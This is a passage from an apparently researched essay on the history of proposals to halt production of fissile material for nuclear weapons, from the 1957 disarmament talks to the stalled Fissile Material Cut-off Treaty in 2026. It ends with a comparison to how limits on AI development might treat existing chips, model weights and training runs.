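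The argument over use was partly about existing stocks. Under a cutoff alone, the United States would have kept a much larger arsenal and the right to use it. A ban on use would have reduced the value of that arsenal without anyone having to count it. But the ban would have been only a promise, and in October the British delegate, Allan Noble, pointed out that Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, had said in March that nuclear weapons were bound to play a leading part in any major war.

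Gromyko gave the main Soviet objections to the cutoff in the General Assembly's First Committee on 10 October. According to the United Nations' *First Committee 867th Meeting*, he said that it "in no way prevented the manufacture of nuclear weapons from materials already produced", so the number of bombs would grow. He also argued that an agreement that stopped production without banning the weapons would legalise their use and make a later ban harder to reach.

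He was right that governments could have kept making bombs from existing stocks. But he was comparing the cutoff with abolition, which nobody knew how to verify. Compared with no agreement, a cutoff in 1959 would probably have slowed the growth of the American arsenal.

The proposed cutoff would also have stopped Soviet production of fissile material for weapons while the Soviet stock was small, as Gullion had hoped. A Soviet official who wanted a large arsenal therefore had good reason to reject it, whatever he thought of Gromyko's arguments.

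Moch had already answered the charge of legalisation at the Subcommittee's last meeting, on 6 September. He said the UN Charter protected every state that respected it, and that nobody could deny the victim of an attack the means to defend itself. This is a fair reply about the use of nuclear weapons, but it does not address their possession. Under the terms Stassen gave Zorin, three governments would have kept nuclear weapons while all the others gave up the right to make them.

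The Soviet government was also asking for the abolition of nuclear weapons, which it had admitted nobody could check. According to the United Nations record, Noble reminded the First Committee of the Soviet text of 10 May 1955 and said there was "no conceivable chance" of a control system that could account for all existing weapons. Moch thought governments could safely destroy their stocks only after inspection of other measures had restored a minimum of confidence. Zorin replied, without explaining how anyone would confirm abolition, that the General Assembly had unanimously made the prohibition of nuclear weapons a goal in 1954 and that the Western governments were isolating one part of it.

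### Inspectors in Soviet plants

In its March plan the Soviet government promised effective international supervision. But in a memorandum to China it said that its delegation would "oppose turning discussion in the subcommittee to the issue of supervision". It said the Western countries had always wanted to turn the discussion that way. The memorandum is useful evidence because it was private, though the Soviet government would have presented its policy favourably even to an ally.

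Noble thought Zorin had revealed the real Soviet objection to the cutoff when he said on 8 July that control would require states to hand over information vital to their security. Noble was summarising an opponent's position, but he cited the verbatim record, so the other delegations could check his summary. He compared the objection to the one the Soviet Union had made to the 1946 American plan for international ownership of atomic plants, although the inspection now proposed was much lighter.

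Moch complained that the Soviet delegation had never described its own idea of control in more than a few dozen vague words. When the Western delegates pressed for details, it told them to agree first on what inspectors would check and work out the methods later. Stassen suggested a smaller step, in which scientists from both sides would design an inspection system for the cutoff and the Soviet government could reject the result. The Soviet delegation refused this too. If the Soviet government had been worried only about an intrusive design, it would have had little to lose by sending scientists, unless it feared that taking part would commit it to a cutoff in principle.

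The Soviet Union did offer some inspection. It proposed control posts on Soviet, American and British territory and in the Pacific to enforce a halt to nuclear tests. On 30 April it also offered zones of aerial inspection, though on terms that suited it. According to Stassen's memorandum, the zone in the Far East and North America would have covered 32 percent of Soviet territory, in a less developed region, and 77 percent of the United States, including its nuclear test sites and a major atomic plant.

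Detecting explosions reveals little about how many bombs a country can make. Inspectors inside the production plants would also have helped other governments estimate the country's existing stock. Lodge had presented this as an advantage of the cutoff, but it was a serious drawback for a government that was well behind and did not admit it.

### Britain's shortage of material

In 1957 Britain had a small arsenal and had only just begun testing hydrogen bombs. The United States could have drawn on its stock for decades after a cutoff, but Britain had not yet made the material it planned to use. Stassen wanted to settle Britain's contribution to the transfers separately because, as he acknowledged to Zorin, Britain had started later.

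The British government publicly supported the cutoff. Noble told the First Committee in October that it was the minimum measure for dealing with nuclear weapons, and the most that inspectors could effectively control under a partial agreement. By then the Soviet Union had rejected the cutoff.

British officials were much less enthusiastic the following spring, when the State Department was considering offering the cutoff separately from the rest of the August package. Burr recounts that on 3 April 1958 they told the Americans that even a temporary shutdown of their plants "could spell economic ruin for the UK", because Britain had a "desperate" need for electric power. Its first nuclear power station, Calder Hall, produced both electricity and plutonium for weapons. But they were objecting to closing the plants, which was only one of the State Department's options. Under an ordinary cutoff,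 Calder Hall could have kept generating electricity as long as its plutonium did not go into weapons.

A month later, at a NATO meeting in Copenhagen, the British said they could accept a cutoff and a halt to tests if verification was "proper" and if the United States would "provide us with the material needed to complete our weapons program". Burr thinks the weapons programme had been their more fundamental concern all along. Gullion had foreseen such a request in 1956.

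The United States and Britain signed a defence agreement on 3 July 1958 and extended it in May 1959. These agreements allowed an exchange of weapon designs and fissile material that Burr calls "unprecedented". Britain supplied plutonium in return for much of what it received. According to later British figures, it sent the United States 5.4 tonnes of plutonium between 1960 and 1979, and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium in exchange.

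The United States could therefore meet Britain's objection, and it turned out to be willing to make the arrangement this required. Under a cutoff, though, the same arrangement would have been awkward, because the United States would have been supplying material for an ally's new weapons from its exempt stock. Gromyko could have cited this as proof that the cutoff did not stop anyone from making bombs. To prevent such transfers, governments would have had to restrict what they could do with existing material as well as new material.

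### France and the right to a first bomb

Stassen's May terms required France to renounce nuclear weapons while others kept theirs. France was unwilling to do so, and Moch estimated that it was two years away from its first test.

In October, Noble argued against a separate halt to tests. He said that other countries could not reasonably be expected to give up indefinitely their sovereign right to make nuclear weapons when the powers that had them were not asked to do the same. He did not mention France, but this was also the French case against the cutoff he was recommending, which exempted existing stocks. The cutoff would have stopped the nuclear powers from making new material, but they would still have had weapons and France would not.

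Moch himself strongly supported the cutoff. At the last meeting he called it the only way to halt the nuclear arms race, and said that a halt to tests alone would let the existing powers keep accumulating weapons and pass them on to others. He had good national reasons for this view, since a test halt alone would have stopped France before its first explosion and left the three powers free to expand arsenals they had already tested.

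By August the terms had become easier for France. Stassen had told Zorin that states without nuclear weapons would renounce their "manufacture, possession, or acquisition". Burr's summary of the August package mentions a promise not to hand over or accept nuclear weapons, but no promise not to make them. One would expect this change if France had objected to the earlier wording.

The cutoff would still have ended France's supply of new weapons material, but perhaps not very soon. The August terms allowed up to two years between the treaty taking effect and the cutoff, so if the treaty had taken effect in July 1958, France could have made plutonium for weapons until as late as July 1960. It actually tested its first bomb in February 1960. The halt to tests would have delayed that explosion, but France could have built up a small stock before the cutoff, and that stock would also have been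 exempt.

### The trouble over Stassen's memorandum

Stassen read his memorandum to Zorin on 31 May, before the allies had agreed to its contents. Much of it concerned them directly. He discussed Britain's share of the transfers, asked all states without nuclear weapons to give up the right to make them, and wanted to move the European inspection zone further east and north. He was willing to examine reductions in the number of air bases, including American bases on allied soil. He wrote that the states concerned would have to consent to the zones and to any base reductions, but the allies would have preferred to hear about these proposals before the Soviet delegation did.

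The timing was especially bad for West Germany. In Washington on 28 May, its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, and Eisenhower declared that a comprehensive disarmament agreement would have to wait until Germany was reunified, though a first, partial agreement could come earlier. Three days later, Stassen was discussing with Zorin a partial agreement that included inspection in central Europe.

The allies also had conflicting fears about Germany. In April Stassen had told Dulles that a substantial group in Britain and France, mostly in trade and commerce, opposed a first disarmament agreement because they believed it would help reunify Germany, whose competition they feared. Adenauer wanted to ensure that disarmament did not leave Germany divided. Any American proposal for central Europe was likely to upset one side or the other.

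Macmillan protested to Eisenhower, and Dulles called Stassen back to Washington, after which Stassen had much less freedom. At the end of July, Dulles went to London himself to present the Western plan for inspection zones. The four Western governments did not present their complete position until 29 August, nearly three months after the memorandum.

Zorin complained at the last meeting that the Western powers had made Adenauer's government "virtually the arbiter" of whether there would be an agreement. Stassen replied that the United States had consulted many governments and given none of them a veto, but Moch said that when the Western delegates spoke for other NATO governments, those governments had already given their assent. A government whose assent is needed has something like a veto over proposals for its own territory, so Zorin's complaint was exaggerated but had some basis.

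The memorandum probably hurt Western diplomacy more than it hurt the chances of a cutoff. It offered the Soviet government a fixed date and a simple exchange of the cutoff for a halt to tests, and the Soviet government did not accept. In June it proposed suspending tests for two or three years without a cutoff. The episode may have made the August package larger, since four governments that have to approve every line tend to add what each of them wants. But Macmillan had said in April, before the memorandum, that too narrow an agreement would be undesirable, so some of the pressure for a broad one already existed.

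### The end of the Subcommittee

Zorin rejected the Western package on 29 August, the day he received it, the China Mail reported. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Apparent Deadlock At London Talks*, Western officials were surprised that he had condemned it without consulting his government. Moch remembered the reply as "incisive as a knife thrust". The speed is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems, because the Soviet delegation had known about most of the package for weeks or months. Zorin had been refusing a cutoff since the spring and did not need new instructions to do so again.

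Eight days later the Subcommittee met for the last time. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (1957) shows that the delegates spent much of that session discussing when to meet again. The Western governments wanted to resume in New York on 1 October, or as soon as the General Assembly finished its general debate. Zorin would not set a date until the Assembly had discussed disarmament. He thought it naive to expect the five governments to agree in two weeks on what they had failed to settle in five and a half months.

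He suggested that their report simply end with the statement that the Subcommittee "has decided to recess". Moch refused to vote for this because he thought it would discourage the whole world. After a long argument, the delegates removed the paragraph. The report then ended with a reference to their work "to date" and did not mention another meeting.

The delegates also disagreed about how close they had come to an agreement. Stassen said they had the outlines of one on a two-year halt to tests, the size of armed forces and a first reduction in armaments. He considered the Soviet refusal of the cutoff the most important obstacle and everything else within a "manageable range" for negotiation. Moch listed seven differences, including military budgets, foreign bases and control, and called the gaps numerous and important. Noble, who was chairing, said there was still a long way to go.

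Moch and Noble were closer to the truth. On armed forces, for example, the delegations had agreed on figures for three stages of reduction, but the Western governments would commit only to the first. Noble explained in October that the later stages depended on progress on political problems, and Gromyko said such conditions had made the figures meaningless. Stassen had staked his reputation on a first agreement and had more reason than the others to think one was within reach.

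On 20 September the Soviet delegation sent the General Assembly a memorandum on partial measures. The Soviet government had adopted the American figures for armed forces and still wanted a separate halt to tests. Gromyko told the First Committee in October that governments could also try a five-year promise not to use nuclear weapons, and then reconsider. The six subjects he listed for early agreement did not include a halt to the production of fissile material.

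Noble and the delegates of 22 other countries asked the Assembly instead to endorse the main points of the August package, including the cutoff, and to have the Subcommittee report again by 30 April 1958. The Assembly passed their resolution on 14 November 1957 by 56 votes to 9, with 15 abstentions. The Soviet bloc had nine votes. Moch had warned in September that a majority could not impose disarmament on a minority that thought it dangerous. He cited the American plan of 1946, which had gone unimplemented for years because the Soviet bloc opposed it.

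The Soviet government had complained all year that four of the Subcommittee's five members belonged to NATO. It now refused to take part in the Subcommittee or the Disarmament Commission with their existing members. The Assembly added 14 countries to the Commission a few days later, but this did not satisfy the Soviet government, and the Subcommittee never met again.

### Weighing the explanations

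Burr emphasises that the August package was "all-or-nothing". This helps to explain why the year ended without any agreement, since both sides wanted some form of halt to tests and the Western governments would not agree to one separately. But it does not explain the failure of the cutoff very well, because the Soviet Union had rejected the cutoff before the package existed, and Khrushchev rejected it again in 1960, when Eisenhower offered it with far fewer conditions.

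Alliance politics slowed the Western governments and probably made their terms harder to accept. Stassen later told the National Security Council that the European inspection zone in the August package must have looked unfair to the Soviet government. But the allies were not blocking the cutoff itself in 1957. Stassen said at the last meeting that, as far as he could recall, every government the United States had consulted favoured it. If the Soviet Union had accepted, Washington would still have had to satisfy Britain and France, and the agreements of 1958 and 1959 suggest it could have satisfied at least Britain.

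The Soviet government was probably not holding out mainly because it was committed on principle to abolishing nuclear weapons, either. By the autumn it was ready to reduce armies, halt tests and open control posts while everyone kept their nuclear weapons. It insisted on destroying the stocks only when the Western governments asked it to stop adding to Soviet stocks.

The two remaining explanations, the unequal stocks and the fear of inspection, are much harder to separate. A cutoff would have made it difficult for the Soviet Union to catch up. Soviet delegates did not say this in 1957. They could hardly say they were behind after claiming in 1955 to be at least level in hydrogen weapons, and no Soviet diplomat openly complained about the American head start until the 1960s. For 1957, the importance of the unequal stocks has to be inferred from their sizes and from what the Soviet government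 refused. Zorin's remark in July and the memorandum to China are more direct evidence of the fear of inspection, but a government that opposed a cutoff for other reasons would also have found inspection a convenient objection.

The two motives also reinforced each other, because inspectors in Soviet plants would have helped the Americans work out how far behind the Soviet Union was. A different American offer might have shown which motive mattered more. If the Soviet Union had refused even when the United States offered to transfer enough of its own material to narrow the gap, inspection would be the better explanation. Inspectors would have needed much less access to confirm that all the plants were closed, so refusing an offer to close them would have pointed to the gap in stocks. In 1957 the United States instead offered nearly equal transfers, which would have widened its relative lead,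 and wanted the plants to keep running.

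## How did later cutoff proposals deal with existing stocks?

Later American proposals also left most existing stocks in place, and the Soviet Union refused them while its own stock was much smaller. The main nuclear powers stopped making weapons material around the end of the Cold War anyway, when they had more than they wanted. Since 1993 governments have tried to turn those halts into a treaty, but they still disagree about how existing stocks should be handled under it.

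### The cutoff on its own

In March 1958 Philip Farley of the State Department proposed offering the cutoff without the rest of the August 1957 package. He also wanted a three-year halt to nuclear tests that would not have to wait for a cutoff. According to Burr, one reason for the change was that nonaligned governments had rejected linking the two.

Once the cutoff was no longer linked to a test halt, it was easier to propose, but the Soviet Union had less reason to accept it. In 1957 the United States had offered to halt testing in return for a cutoff. The three nuclear powers then stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 without agreeing to a cutoff, so the Soviet Union already had most of what Stassen had been prepared to trade.

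The National Security Council debated the cutoff on 18 February 1960, before a summit planned for Paris. Secretary of State Christian Herter, Dulles's successor, said that the cutoff would preserve a ten-to-one American advantage and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Two days earlier, Gerard Smith, the State Department's director of policy planning, had written in support of the cutoff that the United States had more than enough material for its bombers to retaliate after an attack. By then, Burr notes, American plants were making enough material for over 7,000 weapons a year, compared with about 140 in 1950–51.

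Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates and General Twining objected that weapons for shooting down aircraft and missiles needed large amounts of fissile material. Eisenhower called Gates's reservations "one-sided and in a vacuum" because they left out what inspectors would learn in the Soviet Union. He said the United States had always held that it was "not technically feasible to ban the bomb now" and had urged the cutoff as a first step. He thought the cutoff was a good proposal whether or not the Soviet government accepted it.

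Herter's best argument in Washington was also the Soviet Union's best reason to refuse a cutoff. As an inducement, Smith suggested in May that the United States might consider restrictions on giving nuclear weapons to other countries if the Soviet Union agreed to a cutoff. The Defense Department had not approved this. The summit then collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

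In June 1960 the United States made the cutoff part of a package again by putting it in the first stage of a plan for general and complete disarmament. John F. Kennedy's plan of September 1961 dropped the link with cuts in conventional forces. By 1964 American officials were calling the cutoff "separable", meaning they would negotiate it alone if other governments were seriously interested.

### Tritium

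In late 1959, Eisenhower was surprised to hear that a cutoff might ruin the weapons he expected to keep. Charles Coolidge had told the National Security Council that missiles and bombers would become useless within four to five years because the nuclear stockpile would degenerate. He was referring to the small amount of tritium that many weapons contain, mixed with another form of hydrogen. When the weapon starts to explode, the mixture fuses and releases a burst of neutrons that makes much more of the plutonium or uranium split.

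Tritium has a half-life of about 12.3 years, so the share left after *t* years is (1/2)^(*t*/12.3). About 5.5 percent disappears each year:

| Years without new tritium | Share left |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 12.3 | 50% |
| 25 | 24% |

Whether a weapon still works after losing a quarter of its tritium depends on how much spare tritium its designers allowed. Coolidge's figure of four to five years could therefore have been right for some designs, but State Department officials thought he had misunderstood the proposal. Smith asked for someone to remind Eisenhower that the cutoff did not apply to "short half-life elements".

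Eisenhower was less worried than his officials about ending tritium production. At the February meeting he said that if both sides stopped making tritium, Soviet weapons would become less effective too, which would reduce the Soviet ability to destroy the United States. The position paper that followed in March nevertheless excluded tritium. In July 1961 the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep it out of the negotiations entirely, because they could not say in advance how much the United States would need and a production limit would complicate inspection. A Defense Department paper that November advised against mentioning tritium unless serious negotiations began, as Burr recounts.

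Exempting tritium was consistent with leaving existing stocks alone. A government can keep its arsenal without making new plutonium or uranium, but if it stops making tritium, it has to refill some weapons with tritium from others. If it retires about 5.5 percent of its weapons each year, their tritium can keep the rest working. The United States did something like this after 1988, when it made no new tritium for about 15 years and reused tritium from the weapons it was retiring.

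A cutoff that included tritium would therefore have put slow pressure on both sides to shrink their arsenals, without anyone counting the weapons. It would not have forced the arsenals to zero, because engineers can design weapons that need no tritium, though these use more fissile material for the same explosive yield. American officials have continued to exclude tritium from their proposals, while some independent experts want a treaty to cover it.

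### 30,000 kilograms, then 50,000

Stassen had given Zorin 200 kilograms as an example of a transfer to peaceful use. On 16 August 1960 Lodge offered to set aside 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 if the Soviet Union did the same. At their peak, American plants could have replaced that amount in less than five months. If the American projection of 56,000 kilograms of Soviet uranium-235 by mid-1960 was right, Lodge was asking the Soviet Union to set aside more than half its stock.

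Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly the following month that the two countries could also match each other in closing major plants. Closed plants would have been easier to inspect, but the offer raised the same difficulty about equality, because the country with more plants and a larger stock could close several and still have more of both.

By March 1962 American officials were prepared to accept transfers of up to 50,000 kilograms, according to an internal position paper for disarmament talks in Geneva. In public, the American delegation proposed only "agreed quantities". The paper's drafters wrote that under equal transfers "the Soviet stockpile would be depleted before the U.S. stockpile", and they were willing to discuss proportional transfers if the Soviet Union objected. So American officials understood the arithmetic that had made Stassen's formula so favourable to the larger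 side, and still chose equal transfers as their starting position.

The later American offer was for the United States to contribute 60 percent of the material given up and the Soviet Union 40 percent, compared with Stassen's 53 and 47. Suppose the United States had 300 tonnes and the Soviet Union had 100, a ratio of 3 to 1. If each gave up 50 tonnes, they would have 250 and 50, a ratio of 5 to 1. With a 60 to 40 split, the United States would give up 75 tonnes for the Soviet Union's 50, and the ratio would be 4.5 to 1. To keep the ratio at 3 to 1, the United States would have to give up 150 tonnes, a split of 75 to 25.

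In 1965 the Americans added the "demonstrated destruction" of weapons, in which governments would take weapons apart in front of observers and transfer the material inside them. Under a plain transfer, a government could hand over spare material and keep all its weapons. Demonstrated destruction addressed this weakness and, like a plain transfer, required no account of past production.

### The five-year head start

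The Joint Chiefs became more favourable to a cutoff in the early 1960s. In July 1961 they told Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, that a cutoff "would not be disadvantageous" if inspectors could verify it, tests stopped, tritium was exempt and governments could modernise their existing weapons. They calculated that a cutoff on 1 July 1963 would leave the United States with three times as much nuclear material as the Soviet Union.

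That is far below Herter's ten to one, but Herter may have been comparing warheads, since his ratio is close to the warhead ratio in 1960. The Joint Chiefs were comparing material, and they did not think that three times the material would give the United States three times the military strength. They expected the advantage to matter most in battlefield weapons and missile defence, and warned that without a cutoff the Soviet Union might close the gap in battlefield weapons.

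The Defense Department paper of November 1961 predicted that the Soviet Union would refuse a cutoff because it "has not yet met its stockpile requirements" and was reluctant to accept inspection. In February 1964 the chief Soviet delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, asked William Foster, director of the US arms control agency, why the Americans should expect the Soviet Union to accept a cutoff when the United States had been producing fissile material for five years longer.

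Foster replied that the United States had offered to transfer more material than it was asking of the Soviet Union. According to Burr, the American cable on the conversation records no answer from Tsarapkin. Foster was right about the quantities, but a 60-to-40 ratio of transfers would have made up for only a small part of a three-to-one gap.

The American lead was also larger than a five-year head start suggests, because the United States made little material in its first years of production and built most of its capacity in the 1950s. If both countries had produced at the same steady rate, the head start would have mattered less each year. The American stock would have been twice the Soviet stock after 10 years of American production, but only 25% larger after 25 years. A Soviet government that expected to catch up therefore had good reason to wait before accepting a cutoff.

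American interest in the cutoff faded as the Soviet Union caught up. In 1965, the US arms control agency thought the Soviet Union could draw level during the 1970s. In 1968, after governments had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the agency asked President Lyndon Johnson to promote the cutoff again to show that the United States took its disarmament obligations seriously. Johnson did not agree. The Joint Chiefs now said they could not rule out "significant disadvantage" to the United States. Seaborg, of the Atomic Energy Commission, later explained that the cutoff had become less advantageous, if it was advantageous at all, because the American lead in material was shrinking fast.

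Richard Nixon reviewed the cutoff in March 1969. He and his advisers felt they could not abandon the earlier offers, including the 60 to 40 split, but he did not want to pursue them and said to "let it rest there". In 1982 the Soviet Union, which by then had more warheads than the United States, proposed its own cutoff in response to Ronald Reagan's military build-up. Each government had found a cutoff most attractive when its rival was about to gain from further production.

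### Production cuts without a treaty

While Tsarapkin and Foster were arguing, their governments were cutting production. In January 1964 Johnson announced that the United States would reduce its output of enriched uranium by a quarter and shut down four plutonium reactors. On 20 April he announced a further cut in enrichment, bringing the planned reductions to 40 percent for enriched uranium and 20 percent for plutonium. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said the same day that he would stop building two large plutonium reactors and substantially reduce the production of uranium-235 for weapons over several years. Britain announced that it was ending its production of uranium-235 for weapons and phasing out its production of plutonium for weapons.

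These were declarations, without inspectors or any agreement about old stocks. Outsiders could not confirm how far the Soviet cuts went. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964, but it had already made so much that stopping did little to limit its arsenal. It also kept making plutonium for another 24 years.

The United States stopped producing plutonium in 1988, mainly for environmental reasons, and on 13 July 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced that the country would make no more fissile material for weapons. Russia, Britain, France and China also stopped during these years, though China never formally announced it. The British ambassador said in 1995 that Britain had ceased production for explosive purposes, according to a report at the time by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group.

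Five governments had now done voluntarily what Eisenhower had proposed in 1956. None had to declare its stock first, and none had agreed to let others inspect its weapons plants as a condition of stopping. Most had more material than they needed, so they gave up little by stopping. The halts are therefore weak evidence that a government would stop while it still wanted a larger arsenal.

### Russian weapons uranium in American reactors

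Large transfers out of weapons also happened, but on very different terms from the American offers of the 1960s. In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons, ten times the largest amount in the 1962 position paper. The two governments counted this as equivalent to 20,000 warheads, at 25 kilograms each.

Russian plants mixed the uranium with much less enriched uranium. One kilogram at 90 percent makes about 30 kilograms at 4.4 percent, which works in power stations but not in bombs. An American company bought the diluted uranium and sold it as reactor fuel. The last shipment arrived in December 2013. For much of the previous two decades, this fuel had supplied about a tenth of American electricity.

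American monitors could watch the mixing and check how enriched the uranium was. They did not need to know how much Russia had made since the 1940s, and Russia never disclosed it. The purchase removed 500 tonnes from Russia's stock but left outsiders uncertain how much remained. Dilution also made the transfer harder to reverse than the one Stassen proposed, which would have left the material fit for weapons.

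Russia was selling the uranium, so the governments did not have to agree on how much each should give up. Russia badly needed the money in the 1990s and had far more weapons than it could afford to maintain. A 2000 agreement that required each country to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium did less well. The two countries struggled over cost and method, and Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 before either had disposed of its share.

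### The Shannon mandate

President Bill Clinton called for a cutoff treaty at the United Nations in September 1993. In December the General Assembly passed resolution 48/75L without a vote, asking for a ban on production that would be "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable". The resolution, as the Federation of American Scientists (1995) quoted it, described such a treaty as a significant contribution to "nuclear non-proliferation in all its aspects". The resolution did not mention existing stocks. Diplomats now usually call the proposal the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty.

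The job of negotiating it went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has 65 members and decides everything by consensus. In January 1994 the Conference asked a Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, to find out how to proceed. He soon found that the members disagreed about existing stocks, and spent more than a year looking for wording they could all accept.

Shannon (1995), in *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations*, described three views among the delegations. Some thought the negotiators should consider only future production. Others wanted to include past production, and a third group also wanted to discuss how governments managed their material. The mandate the delegations accepted on 23 March 1995 covers a "ban on the production of fissile material", which suits the first group. But they agreed that it "does not preclude any delegation from raising"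 the other subjects.

Under the mandate, a government could bring up existing stocks, and the others could refuse to do anything about them. The Acronym Institute observed that the members had adopted the mandate without solving this problem. That was a reasonable way to start, since governments often settle hard questions during negotiations. But the members had to act by consensus, so a government that expected to lose the argument over stocks could prevent the negotiations from opening.

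The Conference did not set up a negotiating committee until 11 August 1998, a few months after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons. The committee met briefly before the annual session ended, and the Conference did not renew it. In 2006 George W. Bush's administration proposed a text without verification that only the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT would have needed to bring into force. Barack Obama returned to supporting a verified treaty in 2009, and that May the Conference agreed on another programme of work based on Shannon's mandate. Pakistan then prevented the Conference from carrying it out.

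### Pakistan's objection

Pakistan's argument resembles Tsarapkin's, with India in place of the United States. Raza Bashir Tarar, a Pakistani diplomat, told the General Assembly's First Committee that a ban on future production alone would "permanently freeze a strategic disadvantage", as the newspaper Dawn reported. He added that nuclear cooperation in the region would widen the gap. In 2008 the main nuclear exporting countries had made an exception to their rules so that India could import uranium for its civilian reactors, which in principle allowed it to save its own limited uranium for weapons.

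How far Pakistan is behind India depends on what one counts. Researchers estimate that the two countries had similar numbers of warheads in 2025, under 200 each. But India has also separated several tonnes of plutonium from power reactor fuel, which it keeps outside international inspection and says is fuel for a new type of reactor. This plutonium is less convenient for weapons than plutonium from a dedicated military reactor, but a capable state could use it, and a treaty covering only future production would not prevent that.

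Ahmad (2025), in *Statement by Permanent Representative of Pakistan to the UN in Geneva*, made the case again on 10 October, saying that the proposed treaty would exclude "several metric tonnes" of existing stocks, enough to produce thousands of new weapons. He also dismissed proposals that were "cost-free" for the governments making them. Later that autumn, in explaining a vote in the same committee, Pakistan put the excluded stocks at "thousands of tons". The first figure might describe India's plutonium, though a few tonnes would more likely make hundreds of weapons than thousands. The second is too high even for the whole world, which has somewhat under 2,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium combined.

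The complaint about the burden of a ban is sound whichever figure is right. The five main nuclear powers stopped producing fissile material for weapons when they had as much as they wanted, so a ban would have changed little for them, but it would have ended Pakistan's programme while it was still growing.

Pakistan also gains from the delay, because its stock is larger each time the subject comes up. Burr thinks Pakistan was holding up negotiations to build its own stock and catch up with India, much as the Soviet Union had done. The objection could still be sincere, since a government that believes it is behind would do the same.

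In 2015 Pakistan circulated an alternative proposal for a treaty that would include existing stocks. It told the First Committee that this would address regional and global imbalances without discriminating between states. Pakistan has not explained how inspectors would establish what the older nuclear powers made decades ago, though a treaty that reduced known stocks would not necessarily need a complete answer.

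### Declaring some of the old material

Governments could declare part of their existing stocks, which would go further than a ban on new production but stop short of a full account of past production. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, recommended this in 2008. As Burr summarises the plan, governments would declare three kinds of older material and put them under inspection: civilian stocks, material they had already called surplus to their military needs, and highly enriched uranium for military uses other than weapons, mainly submarine and ship reactors.

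All three could otherwise become sources of new weapons after a cutoff. Britain has about 140 tonnes of civilian plutonium, enough for about 17,500 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms for a first bomb. In 2005 the United States set aside 160 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme for naval reactors, enough for 6,400 weapons at 25 kilograms each. Neither government has shown any sign of wanting to use this material in new weapons, but a treaty that relied on their intentions would reassure their rivals no more than the present situation does.

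Inspection would be fairly simple for civilian plutonium, and the IAEA already inspects much of it. Naval fuel is harder to inspect because governments keep its design secret and would not want inspectors to measure it. Governments might let inspectors weigh the uranium before it goes to the fuel factory and again when it leaves an old reactor, but it could spend decades aboard a submarine in between.

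The plan would not affect the material in weapons or in military reserve, which the nuclear powers most want to protect, so it would leave much of Pakistan's general complaint unanswered. It could help with the complaint about India if India agreed to count its power reactor plutonium as civilian. Negotiating over that plutonium might be more realistic than negotiating over the entire history of American and Russian production.

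The General Assembly tried to develop such ideas outside the deadlocked Conference by setting up a group of experts from 25 countries, which met in 2014 and 2015. According to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, the group could make recommendations on a treaty "but not negotiate" one, and had to work by consensus. Pakistan did not join and said it could not accept the group's conclusions.

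### The position in October 2026

Negotiations have still not begun. In autumn 2025 Pakistan declared that the Shannon mandate "has outlived its utility", even though the mandate allows it to raise the issue of existing stocks. Pakistan had evidently decided that this permission was of little use. It voted against a paragraph referring to the 2009 programme of work but supported the rest of the resolution.

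Twelve countries have formed a group to press for immediate negotiations. The United Nations lists the United States, Britain and France among its members, but not Russia, China, India or Pakistan. In May 2026 the NPT review conference ended without an agreed document for the third consecutive time, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The main dispute was over Iran, not the cutoff, but the failure closed off one place where governments might have renewed their commitment to a cutoff treaty. Pakistan held the last presidency of the Conference on Disarmament's 2026 session, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Pakistan Assumes Presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament* (2026). The presidency rotates among the members, so this does not signal a change in any country's position.

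The voluntary halts now look less secure. CISS (2026), a research institute in Islamabad, reports that the United States has criticised China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers without a moratorium on making weapons material. Zhang (2026), in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, estimates from satellite images and Chinese sources that China's enrichment capacity will reach about 15.4 million separative work units (a measure of enrichment effort) a year by the end of 2026, roughly double the 2020 level. He concludes that China is expanding mainly for nuclear power but probably also for weapons.

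That capacity is about what the United States would have needed for its peak output of 80 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium a year. China needs most of it for reactor fuel, but even 1 percent could enrich enough uranium for about 30 weapons a year. Zhang infers China's purpose from the timing of the expansion and the capacity left over after civilian needs, so his evidence about weapons is indirect. If he is right, China now has the same reason to avoid a cutoff as the Soviet Union had in 1964. It is still enlarging its arsenal, and the United States and Russia each made hundreds of tonnes more material than China has before they stopped.

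## What are the existing stocks in AI, and how do proposed limits treat them?

A limit on future AI development could exempt the chips already in data centres, the models companies have already trained, the methods they use, and the training runs in progress when the limit takes effect. Governments could find and count most large groups of chips, but not the copies of a model. The most detailed draft treaty, which no government has adopted, would put existing chips under inspection and let people keep running existing models. The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, has rules for older models but does not cap training or chips.

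### Chips, weights, methods and unfinished runs

An AI model is a large set of numbers called weights. Developers train it by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting the weights until its answers improve. They measure the calculations this takes, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications. They train models on thousands of linked AI chips, which are specialised processors. Running a finished model for users, known as inference, also needs chips, but each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training.

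| Asset | How well can outsiders count it? | How hard is it to copy? | Does it wear out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installed chips | Well in large data centres, poorly in small groups | Very hard without an advanced factory | Within years |
| Model weights | They can count known models but not copies | Easy for anyone who has the file | No |
| Known methods | Hardly at all | Easy if published, harder if it takes experience | No, though people can lose skills |
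| Training runs under way | Well, if inspectors can see the chips | Easy to save and move the partly trained weights | Ends within weeks or months |

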